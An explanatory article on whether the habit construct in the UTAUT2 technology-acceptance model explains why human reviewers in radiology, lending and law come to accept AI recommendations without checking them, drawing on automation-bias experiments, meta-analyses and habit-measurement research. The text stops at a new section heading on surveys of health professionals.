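# Habit in UTAUT2 and the routine acceptance of AI recommendations by reviewers in medicine, finance and law

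## What a reviewer of AI recommendations does, and where checking can drop out

In medicine, finance and law, artificial intelligence (AI) often makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. A program marks a suspicious region on a brain scan, and a radiologist writes the diagnosis. A credit model scores a loan application, and a loan officer approves or refuses it. A language model drafts a court brief, and a lawyer signs it. Each of these people is a reviewer, someone with authority to accept, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect.

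Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what a reviewer must do in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must actually assess each case before the decision reaches the person it concerns, and must have the authority to change the decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some decisions would then go out with no human involvement.

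How well review works as a safeguard depends on the reviewer's attention. After some hundreds of sound recommendations, a reviewer may keep pressing "accept" but stop looking at anything else. Habit is a plausible cause, and it is already part of UTAUT2, the second Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (2012), a well-known model that predicts from people's survey answers whether they will use a technology. Whether habit, as UTAUT2 measures it, explains why the reviewer no longer checks depends on what exactly the reviewer has stopped doing.

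### The steps of one review

A single review follows roughly this sequence: the reviewer reads the recommendation, looks at other evidence, compares the two and decides. The reviewer may or may not learn later how the case turned out. Gaube and colleagues describe much the same sequence as a loop, in which an overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors again to see what the intervention did.

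One of their examples is a tool that searches head CT scans for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull), flags suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. The radiologist reads the flag and then examines the images. Suppose the tool mislabels a harmless calcium deposit as blood. The radiologist sees that the images do not support the flag, judges that a false alarm could lead to needless treatment, and changes the report. A follow-up scan may later show whether the radiologist was right, or a senior colleague may audit the case.

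For the loan officer, the recommendation is a low credit score with "refuse" beside it. The other evidence is the applicant's payslips and bank statements, and perhaps a phone call. Comparing the two might reveal a debt that the model counted but the applicant has since paid off. Outcomes are harder to learn here than in radiology. The officer will eventually find out whether an approved loan was a mistake, but refused applicants usually leave without the officer finding out whether they would have repaid.

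The lawyer reads the AI-drafted brief, looks up each cited case in a legal database, compares what the court held with what the draft claims it held, and then signs or corrects the brief. If the lawyer misses a false citation, the other side or the judge may point it out, but only if one of them checks.

Checking means consulting evidence other than the AI output that could show the output to be wrong. For a legal brief, this includes opening the cited case but not rereading the brief for style. A reviewer can skip checking and still read the recommendation and make a decision, and the resulting file may look the same as one from a careful review.

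Checking can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the reviewer's state of mind. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Acting on it then takes authority, skill, willingness and a remedy that is workable at that moment. A loan officer who cannot open the bank statements cannot check the score against them. A radiologist whose department rewards speed has a reason to skip the images even without a habit of doing so.

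The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were shown AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra work, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. We cannot tell from an uncorrected error alone whether the person missed it or noticed it and let it through.

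*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which prescribing software logged the students' checks. The researchers gave 120 medical students in their final two years of study lists of medicines to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the system raised an alert about the dangerous medicine. In others it missed the danger and raised a false alert about a safe medicine, and in the rest the alerts were off. The system included a standard drug reference, and the researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, so they should always double check.

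The same group analysed the log in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), leaving out the scenarios in which it had interrupted the students. The students opened the reference at least once in 64.7% of scenarios. Thirty-four of them opened it in every scenario, and 11 never opened it. In scenarios where students opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it when the alerts were off, 26.6% when the alerts were faulty and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. So checking can decrease without stopping entirely.

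### Use, agreement, unchecked acceptance and error

People often run together four things that a reviewer may be doing.

Using the tool is the broadest of the reviewer's behaviors, since it includes both accepting and overriding recommendations. Two radiologists who run every scan through the software use it equally, even if one overrides it several times a day and the other never does. A survey question about how often they use it would get the same answer from both.

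Lawmakers and hospital managers hope that reviewers who agree with a recommendation have checked it first. This means the reviewer has consulted evidence that could have contradicted the output and found that it did not.

Unchecked acceptance is a single act of accepting an output without consulting such evidence. Routine acceptance is unchecked acceptance that has become the reviewer's usual response. Neither definition implies that the output is wrong. With a good system, most outputs accepted unchecked are correct, and a reviewer who often accepts them this way may go months without a recorded error.

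A reviewer accepts wrongly when they let a mistaken output through. A wrong acceptance is weak evidence that the reviewer did not check. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports from the prescribing log that 45.9% of students who had opened the reference entry contradicting a false alert obeyed the alert anyway. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Opening the entry did help, since students who left it closed made the mistake more often.

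### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The easiest figure for an organisation to collect is the share of recommendations its reviewers accept. The organisation cannot tell from this figure alone whether reviewers checked the recommendations before accepting them, or whether they were right to accept them.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 of them are right. A careful reviewer who checks every one, catches all 50 errors and never rejects a right answer accepts 95% of them, which a manager might mistake for accepting recommendations without checking. A reviewer who accepts everything has a rate of 100%, while one who rejects one recommendation in twenty at random, without looking at any, accepts about 95%, the same as the careful reviewer.

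| Reviewer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all, catches every error | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Accepts everything | 950 | 50 | 100% |
| Rejects one in twenty at random | about 902 | about 48 | about 95% |

The best reviewer and the random one have the same acceptance rate, but the random one accepts nearly every error. Let *r* be the share of right recommendations that a reviewer accepts, and *w* the share of wrong ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, the acceptance rate is 0.95*r* + 0.05*w*. The danger is a high *w*, but raising *w* from 0 (every error caught) to 1 (every error missed) raises the acceptance rate by only five percentage points. If the system is right 99% of the time, the increase is only one point, so as the system improves, we can learn less about its reviewers from the acceptance rate.

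A short run of acceptances is even weaker evidence about whether a reviewer is checking. If a system is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, twenty recommendations in a row will all be right about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and a perfect reviewer would accept all twenty.

The same problem appeared in an experiment with less accurate AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people use AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another version, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. Overall acceptance was therefore about 65% with the first version and 74% with the second. The share of trials in which participants either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice also rose, from about 62% to about 67%. This share rose because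 participants were more willing to follow advice that was usually right, although they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

Researchers call the missing ability "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. People who accept whatever an accurate system suggests may perform very well, but by this definition they are only complying.

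The raw acceptance rate is more informative if it excludes cases where the reviewer would have agreed with the AI anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where a participant's first judgment differed from the recommendation, and counts it separately for right and wrong advice. Where no first judgment was recorded, the researchers estimated it from a control group that worked without AI. In the 1,000-case example, if a reviewer would have reached the same answer alone in 900 cases, only the other 100 are informative. Even those 100 don't show whether the reviewer checked the recommendation. A loan officer who switches from "approve" to "refuse" after seeing the score may have reread the bank statements before switching, or may simply have deferred to the AI.

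To know whether someone checked, we need a record of the checking, such as the prescribing log. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, which predates a 2025 change in UK law, the ICO asks organisations to analyse why reviewers accept or reject outputs as well as how often. Reviewers should not apply recommendations "in a routine fashion", but routine agreement counts against them when they also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the outputs. The careful reviewer with the 95% rate would pass that test, given decent records.

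### Habit, complacency and automation bias

Several terms compete to describe what has happened when checking drops out.

Habit is a learned tendency to repeat a response when a familiar cue appears, with little deliberation. For a loan officer, the cue might be a green box around the score, and the response might be clicking "approve". A habit can be good or bad. A pharmacist who opens the drug reference at every alert without thinking about it has a useful habit.

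*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on automation complacency, finds that most definitions of the term share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than is optimal or than a norm requires, and performs badly as a result. So a radiologist who misses an AI tool's error on a head CT can be called complacent only by some standard of how much checking the scan needed.

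Automation bias is using an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Bengio and colleagues define it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Their definition fits the students who read the drug reference and still obeyed the false alert, while the idea of replacing one's own search fits those who never opened it.

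Two kinds of error can follow. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a student withholds a safe medicine because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a student prescribes a dangerous medicine because no alert appeared. Both were common in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues. With the alerts off, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. They missed it in 8.3% when the alerts were correct and in 77.8% when the system failed to flag it. They withheld the safe comparison medicine in 7.4% of scenarios with the alerts off and in 64.3% when a false alert warned against it. Correct alerts prevented many errors, so it is understandable that students relied on them.

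The ICO treats "automation bias" and "automation-induced complacency" as two names for routinely relying on an output and no longer questioning it. Treating them as the same may do no harm for a regulator, since the failure to review is the same either way, but it obscures why people stopped questioning the output.

Does habit, as UTAUT2 measures it, explain why reviewers come to accept recommendations routinely? And how does habit differ from automation complacency, when both can lead a reviewer to click the same button? The prescribing experiment gives some reason to distinguish the two. The students spent less of their time checking when the alerts were on, but the simulated system was new to them and they had only nine patients, which is very little repetition for a habit to form.

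## How UTAUT2 uses habit to predict technology use

UTAUT2 is based on an older model for the workplace, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). The information systems researcher Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight earlier theories to create UTAUT, which they published in 2003. In field studies that followed employees over time, UTAUT accounted for about 70% of the variation in their intentions to use a new system and about half of the variation in their use of it.

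Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, adapted UTAUT to consumers, who choose their own technology and pay for it themselves. They also responded to the criticism that UTAUT and its predecessors treat use as something people decide on and then do. That describes someone trying a new phone service better than someone who has opened the same app every morning for two years. Adding habit lets the model account for past learning that affects use without a new decision each time.

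### The predictors and the moderators

UTAUT2 keeps the four predictors of the original UTAUT. Performance expectancy is how much people expect the technology to help them with what they do. Effort expectancy is how easy they find it to use, so a high score means little effort. Social influence is how strongly they believe that people who matter to them want them to use it. Facilitating conditions are the resources and support they believe they have, such as a suitable phone or someone to ask when something goes wrong.

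Venkatesh, Thong and Xu added three more predictors. Hedonic motivation is the fun or pleasure of using the technology. Price value is what people think they get from the technology, weighed against what it costs them. Habit is how much people tend to use the technology automatically because they have learned to.

A radiologist could answer most of the questions in a UTAUT2 survey about a tool that reads head scans. The tool might save time and be easy to use, the head of department might want everyone to use it, and the IT desk might be available to help. The questions about price would make little sense, since the hospital pays.

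Age, gender and experience are moderators, meaning they change the strength of a predictor's effect. Experience is the time since a person first used the technology. It differs from habit because two people who both started three months ago may have used the technology very differently since, and perhaps only one has formed a habit.

The original UTAUT had a fourth moderator, voluntariness, which is how free people feel not to use the technology. Venkatesh and colleagues dropped it from UTAUT2 because no employer requires consumers to use a technology, so nearly all consumers would get the same score and voluntariness could not explain differences between them. UTAUT2, the version that includes habit, therefore doesn't account for whether people have to use the technology, although many reviewers of AI recommendations have no say in whether they use the system.

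### The two equations

Suppose that we standardise every score, so that 0 is the average respondent and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. Without the moderators, the model then consists of two weighted sums. Intention depends on all seven predictors, while use depends on intention, habit and facilitating conditions:

BI = *b*₁PE + *b*₂EE + *b*₃SI + *b*₄FC + *b*₅HM + *b*₆PV + *b*₇H + *e*₁

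U = *c*₁BI + *c*₂H + *c*₃FC + *e*₂

BI is behavioural intention, a person's stated plan to keep using the technology, and U is use. H is habit, and the other capitals are the initials of the remaining six predictors. The researchers estimate the weights, *b* and *c*, from the survey answers. Each *e* is the part the predictors do not explain.

Enjoyment and price can affect use only by changing people's intentions. Habit appears in the equations for both intention and use, so it can affect use both directly and through intention. The full model adds interaction terms such as habit × experience, which allow habit to have a larger effect on experienced users than on new ones.

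### The Hong Kong survey

Venkatesh and colleagues estimated the weights by surveying mobile internet users in Hong Kong. They recruited respondents with a banner advertisement on a popular web portal for government services and offered a prize draw. They got 4,127 valid responses. Four months later they asked the same people how much they used mobile internet, and 2,220 replied. They then removed those who had never used it, which left 1,512 people, 601 of them women. The average age was about 31, and the average experience with mobile internet was about two years.

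For the predictors and intention, respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For use, they reported how often, from "never" to "many times per day", they used each of six applications: text messages, picture messages, ringtone and logo downloads, Java games, web browsing and e-mail. The use score therefore reflects both how many applications a person used and how often.

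In the model without moderators, the estimates were:

BI = .21PE + .16EE + .14SI + .16FC + .23HM + .14PV + .32H

U = .33BI + .24H + .15FC

Habit was the strongest predictor of intention, ahead of enjoyment and usefulness. Intention was the strongest predictor of use, and habit came next.

These equations accounted for 44% of the variation in intention and 35% of the variation in use. Venkatesh and colleagues also ran the older model on the same data, and it accounted for 26% of the variation in use. Habit is the only new term in the use equation, so the gain of nine percentage points is a fair measure of what it added. The weight of intention fell from .43 to .33 because some of the effect previously attributed to intention was due to habit, or at least to whatever the habit questions measured.

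With the moderators included, the model explained 74% of the variation in intention and 52% of the variation in use. Intention predicted use less well among people who had used the technology longer, and its main effect dropped to .08, which was not significantly different from zero. Papers often quote the 52%, but that figure depends on many interaction terms involving age, gender and experience that few later studies have tested.

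### What one standard deviation more habit predicts

When two respondents report the same intention and facilitating conditions, but one scores a standard deviation higher on habit, the use equation predicts that this person's use will be .24 standard deviations higher. If use scores are normally distributed, that is the distance from the median to about the 59th percentile. The difference between two individuals is modest, but it could add up across a large workforce.

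People whose habit is one standard deviation stronger report intentions that are .32 standard deviations stronger, which predicts about .11 more use (.32 × .33). The total association between habit and use is about .35, and roughly 70% of it does not pass through intention. These figures describe differences between people, since the study did not try to strengthen anyone's habit and measure the effect.

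Habit had a higher simple correlation with use than intention did (.49 against .42), but a lower weight in the equation (.24 against .33). A predictor's correlation with use should equal its own weight plus, for each other predictor, that predictor's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two. Habit correlates at .40 with intention and at .26 with facilitating conditions, which have a weight of .15, so its correlation with use should be .24 + (.33 × .40) + (.15 × .26), or about .41. The same calculation for intention gives about .50. These results would be close to the published correlations if the two published values were swapped, so it is hard to tell from this study alone whether habit or intention predicts use better.

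### The stored-intention route and the automatic route

In UTAUT2, habit predicts technology use even after people's intentions are taken into account. Venkatesh and colleagues explain this by describing two routes from habit to use, with the example of a commuter who checks e-mail on a phone.

On the stored-intention route, a commuter who has checked e-mail in taxis for months has come to see this as useful and has formed a standing intention to do it. Getting into a taxi triggers that intention, which leads the commuter to take out the phone without weighing the decision again.

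On the automatic route, a situation triggers the behaviour without the person first forming an intention. The commuter has taken out the phone in taxis so often that getting into one now prompts them to do it.

In the equations, the stored-intention route is the path from habit through intention to use (.11), and the automatic route is the direct path from habit to use (.24). However, the survey did not observe the cues that trigger automatic responses. The .24 is the link between habit and use that remains after accounting for people's answers to three questions about their plans. Automatic responses could produce this remaining link, but so could intentions that the three questions missed.

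Both routes require a stable context, because a cue only works if it returns in a recognisable form. Venkatesh and colleagues saw this as a difficulty for consumer technology, where devices and the places people use them keep changing. They reasoned that people who notice such changes less would rely more on habit. From earlier psychological research, they predicted that habit would matter most among older men with long experience, and their data supported this. An insurance claims reviewer who works on the same screen all day has a much more stable context than a commuter with a phone.

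The routes also differ in how a habit might end. If a cue triggers the action directly, changing the cue may be enough to break the habit. Venkatesh and colleagues expect changing the underlying beliefs to work better when the cue triggers a stored intention. A loan officer with such an intention would need a reason to think less of the credit model, and redesigning the screen might have little effect.

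### Where the construct came from and how the survey measures it

Venkatesh and colleagues took habit from research on why people keep using a system after adopting it. In *How Habit Limits the Predictive Power of Intention*, Limayem, Hirt and Cheung (2007) pointed out that earlier work had focused on first adoption and assumed that intention determines use. That assumption is less safe for continued use, since people tend to do automatically what they do often. Venkatesh and colleagues report that Limayem, Hirt and Cheung found that habit predicted use over and above intention, and that intention mattered less as habit grew stronger.

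UTAUT2 adopts their definition of habit but has no term for the interaction they found between habit and intention. In its equation for use, a one-standard-deviation increase in habit raises predicted use by the same amount whether a person's intention is strong or weak. Instead, the effect of intention weakens as the person gains experience over the months.

The distinction between the two routes comes from Kim, Malhotra and Narasimhan (2005), who compared them as competing explanations of automatic use. Venkatesh and colleagues included both in one model and expected the strength of each to vary from person to person.

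Researchers had measured habit in two ways. Some counted how much a person had used the technology before, and others asked people whether their use felt automatic. Venkatesh and colleagues chose to ask, with four statements that they adapted from a 2003 paper by Limayem and Hirt:

| Statement | Used in the analysis? |
|---|---|
| "The use of mobile Internet has become a habit for me." | Yes |
| "I am addicted to using mobile Internet." | Yes |
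| "I must use mobile Internet." | Yes |
| "Using mobile Internet has become natural to me." | No |

The researchers dropped the last statement, that using the technology has become natural, because answers to it correlated too weakly with the other habit answers and too strongly with answers on other scales. This is a standard reason for removing an item, but it changed what the scale covers. Of the four statements, the dropped one is perhaps the closest to saying that one uses the technology without thinking. The remaining three are about having a habit, being addicted and having to use the technology.

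Someone can agree with "I must" for reasons unrelated to habit. A commuter may mean that they feel compelled to look at their phone, whereas a nurse would mean that the hospital allows no other way to order medicines. Because the model no longer includes voluntariness, nothing else in it would distinguish the two. All four statements are also about using a technology, not about how carefully people read what it shows them.

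The habit scale also resembles the intention scale. One of the three intention statements is that the respondent will always try to use mobile internet in their daily life. A person who says they are addicted to mobile internet would probably agree with that too, so the questionnaire may not separate habit from intention as clearly as the equations do.

### What later studies found

Most studies that build on UTAUT2 leave habit out. Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi (2018), in *Use of 'Habit' is Not a Habit in Understanding Individual Technology Adoption*, identified 66 empirical studies based on the model, and only 23 used habit. Of the other 43, 28 gave no reason for leaving it out. Most of the rest examined people at an early stage of adoption. A Portuguese study of mobile payment, for example, omitted habit because the service was considered too new for anyone to have a habit of using it. Omitting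 habit in such cases is sensible, but it means that what we know about habit comes mostly from established products.

In studies that included habit, its average weight was .28 for intention (18 studies) and .27 for use (13 studies, 95% confidence interval .16 to .38). On average, the moderators age and gender made practically no difference to the effect of habit, although only two or three studies had tested each moderating effect.

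Three of the studies found no significant effect of habit on intention, use or both. Two of them were about learning software that students had to use. Tamilmani and colleagues suggest that the students used it out of compulsion and social pressure, and they advise researchers not to use the habit construct where use is mandatory. This advice is relevant to studies of banks and hospitals, where use may also be mandatory.

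Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi (2020) later pooled 60 studies in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology* and found that the path from intention to use was the strongest in the model, with an average weight of .38. All 21 studies that tested this path found a significant effect. Estimates for the direct path from habit to use ranged from −.13 to .68. The researchers think habit predicts use better for mature technologies that people use every day, while intention predicts it better for new or rarely used ones.

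A much larger meta-analysis puts habit ahead. Blut, Chong and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, gathered 1,935 samples with 737,112 users in 77 countries. Venkatesh is one of the co-authors. When they fitted UTAUT2 to the pooled data, habit had nearly twice the weight of intention in predicting use:

| Path | Venkatesh and colleagues, 2012 | Tamilmani and colleagues, 2020 | Blut and colleagues |
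|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use | .33 | .38 | .20 |
| Habit to use | .24 | .27 | .37 |
| Facilitating conditions to use | .15 | .18 | .15 |
| Habit to intention | .32 | .28 | .40 |

The two meta-analyses probably disagree in part because of their methods. Tamilmani and colleagues averaged the weights that each study reported. Twenty-one studies reported a path from intention to use, but only 13 reported one from habit. In at least eight studies, therefore, the estimate for intention did not account for habit and could include some of habit's effect, as it did in Hong Kong before habit was added to the equation. Blut and colleagues pooled the correlations first and then fitted the whole model at once, so their estimates for intention and habit each accounted for the other. Their equation explained 36% of the variation in use, almost the same as the original 35%.

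The weights of habit and intention are also not very stable. When Blut and colleagues added four more predictors, such as how well a technology fits the user's way of life, the weight of habit rose to .56 and that of intention fell to −.17. The negative weight probably doesn't mean that people who intend to use a technology use it less. Habit and intention correlate at .66 in these data, and when predictors overlap this much, small changes to a model can shift a lot of weight from one to the other. There is good evidence that habit predicts use, but it is unclear how much of the prediction comes from habit and how much from intention.

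Blut and colleagues found 24 samples that linked habit with use, but only four of them, with 1,280 people in all, consisted of employees. The correlation was .61 among employees and .55 among consumers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This gives no sign that habit matters less at work, but four samples are too few to be sure, and some of those employees may have been free not to use the system.

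Results also vary widely between studies. Cavalcanti, Oliveira and Santini (2022), in *Drivers of digital transformation adoption*, reviewed 88 studies of newer digital technologies and ranked habit, intention and satisfaction among the best predictors of use. But for 41 of the 48 pooled relationships, at least 90% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Many other studies measure intention but not use. For instance, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing behavioral intention to use e-learning in higher education*, pooled research on e-learning during the COVID-19 pandemic with intention as the outcome.

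If habit gradually takes over from intention, studies that follow the same people over time should show it. *The role of habit in information systems continuance* reports that the effect of intention on use weakened over time as habit increasingly diluted it. *Use IT again?* (2022) reports that the effect of intention grew over time in a longitudinal study of people who used a system for practical purposes and could have chosen another. Neither study tested why, but perhaps having an alternative gives people a reason to keep deciding which system to use, in which case reviewers with only one system would be more like the people in the earlier study.

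### Same-source answers and past behaviour

The Hong Kong data were all self-reported, which is a common objection to research of this kind. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Others see themselves as heavy phone users and answer every question accordingly. Either tendency would raise the scores for habit, intention and use together, so the three would correlate even if habit had no effect on the other two. Researchers call this common method variance.

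Venkatesh and colleagues replied that they had measured use four months after the predictors, so a passing mood could not have affected both sets of answers. They also added a general "method" factor to their statistical model to capture whatever all the answers had in common. It explained less than 2% of the variance in the answers, against about 70% for the constructs that the questions were meant to measure. Finally, they estimated the bias at .02, the second-smallest positive correlation between any two survey items. Subtracting this from every correlation hardly changed the results.

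The four-month gap is the best of these replies, but it does not address lasting tendencies. Someone who thinks of themselves as a heavy user in March will probably still think so in July. The subtraction is a weak test because taking .02 from a correlation of .49 leaves .47, which could hardly have changed the results much. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend that later studies use objective measures of use, or experiments that change the predictors. A log like the one in the prescribing experiment would answer the objection for use, but habit would still be measured by what people say about themselves.

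Past behaviour also makes it hard to tell whether habit causes later use. People who used mobile internet a lot before the survey probably also used it a lot four months later, and they may have done so because of a long commute, a generous phone contract or a job that required constant e-mail. If such people also tend to say that they have a habit, then habit will predict later use even if these lasting circumstances, rather than habit, cause it. *The role of habit in information systems continuance* found that earlier use had a strong effect on continued use.

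Venkatesh and colleagues asked people about habit directly because critics had objected to studies that treated past use as habit. They also kept experience separate from habit. The two correlated at only .19, so habit was not just a matter of how long people had used the technology.

But the number of months since first use is a poor measure of how much someone used the technology in that time. The researchers asked about use only once, at the end, so they could not compare people who had used mobile internet equally at the start. A stricter study would measure use at both the start and the end, preferably from system logs, and test whether people with higher habit scores later used the technology more than others who started at the same level.

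## Using an AI tool and accepting its output without checking

Even with usage logs at both the start and the end, a study of this kind would only show whether habit predicts how often people use a technology. It would not show a hospital manager whether radiologists look at the scan before they accept the software's finding.

Venkatesh and colleagues did not offer their habit scale as a measure of whether people check a tool's output. Anyone who explains unchecked acceptance with UTAUT2 is therefore using a predictor of tool use to predict a different behaviour, and social psychologists learned decades ago that this often fails.

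### Matching the predictor to the behaviour

By the late 1960s, psychologists had published at least 45 studies that compared people's attitudes with what they did. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) reports that Wicker reviewed this work in 1969, found that the correlations were rarely above .30 and often near zero, and more or less recommended giving up on attitudes.

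Ajzen and Fishbein thought the researchers had been comparing the wrong things. A typical study measured a broad attitude, such as how people felt about religion, and tried to predict a single act from it. When Ajzen and Fishbein asked people about 100 religious behaviours, attitudes towards religion mostly predicted individual behaviours poorly, but they correlated between .61 and .71 with the total across all 100.

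This led to the principle of compatibility, under which the predictor and the behaviour should match in action, target, context and time. To predict whether people will enrol (action) in a continuing education course (target) at a local college (context) the next time it is offered (time), we should ask how they feel about doing exactly that, rather than how they feel about education. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) reviewed the research and found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only where at least the action and the target matched.

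A later meta-analysis, which Ajzen and colleagues describe, covered eight studies that varied how closely the attitude measured matched the behaviour and held everything else constant. Attitudes towards the behaviour itself correlated with it at .54, and general attitudes at .13. Squaring these correlations shows that attitudes towards the behaviour explained about 29% of the variation in it, and general attitudes less than 2%.

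This research is about attitudes, but the principle should apply at least as well to habits. A habit connects a cue to a particular response, so there is no obvious reason why the strength of one habit should tell us about a different response to a different cue. The UTAUT2 habit scale and unchecked acceptance match poorly:

| Element | UTAUT2 habit scale | Unchecked acceptance by a radiologist |
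|---|---|---|
| Action | Using | Accepting without examining the images |
| Target | The technology as a whole | One flag on one scan |
| Context | Not specified | The reporting screen at work |
| Time | Not specified | Before signing the report |

Reviewers' habit scores could mislead us about whether they check an AI tool's output. For example, a radiologist who opens the software with every head scan might strongly agree that using it has become a habit, and so get a high score, but still examine every image before looking at the flag. A loan officer who covers for a colleague once a month would get a low habit score because they rarely use the credit model. But this officer might not know where to find the bank statements, assume the model's output is right and accept it every time without checking.

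These two cases show that the scale does not measure checking, but habit scores and checking could still be related among reviewers in general. We would have to measure both to find out.

### Starting a review and carrying it out

Habit can also operate at more than one point in an activity. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of taking a shower. Waking up may prompt a person to shower without any decision. Once the person is in the shower, turning on the hot water prompts soaking, which prompts lathering, and so on.

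Psychologists call the habit of starting an activity "instigation" and the habits involved in carrying it out "execution". Gardner and colleagues expect that disrupting the habit of starting a shower would lead to fewer showers, while changing the habits involved in showering might lead to shorter ones.

A person can have a habit of using an AI tool without having a habit of accepting its output unchecked, and vice versa. A lawyer may think hard about whether to use a language model for a brief, then sign the draft after the same few quick steps every time. Another may open the model each morning without thinking but carefully look up every cited case.

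UTAUT2 predicts how often people use a technology, which depends mainly on whether they start using it on a given occasion. Unchecked acceptance is part of how a reviewer carries out the review, and people seem to do many things out of habit that they did not start out of habit. In *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing. Participants had started 65% of the behaviours habitually and were carrying out 88% habitually, so they were carrying out at least 23% habitually without having started them that way. The percentages may be quite different for professional review, because the participants were judging their own everyday activities.

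The line between starting an activity and carrying it out depends on how we describe the activity. Clicking "accept" is one step in carrying out a scan review, but if we describe the activity as clicking "accept", the appearance of the flag may start it. Gardner and colleagues treat the distinction as a practical one, since the same psychological mechanism underlies both. Survey questions should therefore name the exact act instead of asking about "using the tool".

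### Asking reviewers about automatic acceptance

Health psychologists usually measure habit with the Self-Report Habit Index. It has 12 statements that begin "Behaviour X is something…", and the researcher replaces "Behaviour X" with the behaviour under study. The statements cover how automatic and frequent the behaviour is, and how much it is part of the person's identity.

The statements about frequency make the measure seem better at predicting behaviour than it is, because they overlap with the behaviour being predicted. Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, therefore asked seven psychologists which of the 12 statements were about automaticity, and kept the four that every judge was at least 90% certain about. This short version was reliable and still correlated with behaviour. Using it, they also found that, as expected, the link between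 intention and behaviour weakened as habit grew stronger.

| | UTAUT2 habit scale | Self-Report Habit Index | Automaticity subscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Content | Having a habit, being addicted, having to use | Automaticity, frequency, identity | Automaticity |
| Behaviour | Using a technology | Any that the researcher names | Any that the researcher names |

Someone can agree with the UTAUT2 statements without acting automatically. For example, people who feel addicted to their phones may notice every time they pick them up.

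Because researchers can fill in the behaviour, they can also ask about one part of an activity. In an exercise trial for adults with epilepsy, *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Appropriateness of an 8-Week Supervised Aerobic Exercise Intervention* (2026), participants answered one set of automaticity statements about going for a session and another about preparing for it. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* applies habit to whether hospital staff follow the privacy policy, which concerns how they handle the records rather than how often they use them.

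A version for reviewers of AI recommendations could begin: "When an AI recommendation appears on my screen, accepting it without opening the record is something…" Four endings, adapted from the automaticity subscale, would complete it:

- "that happens automatically."
- "I don't need to remind myself to do."
- "I do without thinking."
- "I have often begun before I notice."

For a doctor, "the record" would be the patient's chart. A loan officer's version would mention the bank statements, and a lawyer's the cited cases. The wording specifies the action, the target and the context, and the instructions could add a time period, such as the past four weeks.

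These statements measure how automatic the act feels, so a survey would also have to ask how often it happens: "Of the last 20 recommendations you accepted, for how many did you open the record first?" A loan officer who decides every afternoon to skip the bank statements to clear the queue would score low on automaticity but accept almost everything unchecked. The survey could also repeat the four statements for "opening the record before I accept", since checking can be automatic too.

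The statement about reminding oneself fits badly, because nobody needs a reminder not to open a record. The original statements were about doing something, but half of this behaviour is leaving the record unopened. "Clicking 'accept' straight after reading the recommendation" might work better, though it no longer mentions the record. Researchers would need to test both versions with real reviewers.

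People may find it hard to report on what they do automatically. Gardner and Tang (2013), in *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, asked 20 students to think aloud while they filled in habit questionnaires, and found problems in 10% of the responses. Some students were not confident judging whether they had acted automatically, and some struggled to recall what they had done or what had prompted it. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* repeats the common criticism that such scales rely on people's insight into behaviour that is supposed to happen with little thought.

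However, *Habit-formation strategies enhance long-term outcomes of a self-compassionate touch micropractice* (2026) cites research linking scores on the automaticity subscale to a laboratory test of habit, in which people kept responding to cues even after the reward for doing so had lost its value. The scores therefore probably contain some information about automaticity.

Professionals have an additional reason to give inaccurate answers. Lawyers who admit to signing briefs without opening the cases they cite are admitting to bad practice, while a student loses nothing by admitting to automatic snacking. Anonymity would help, but a system log is better evidence than any questionnaire of whether someone opened a record. The questionnaire is more useful for finding out whether skipping the record felt like a decision.

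### What surveys of health professionals have measured

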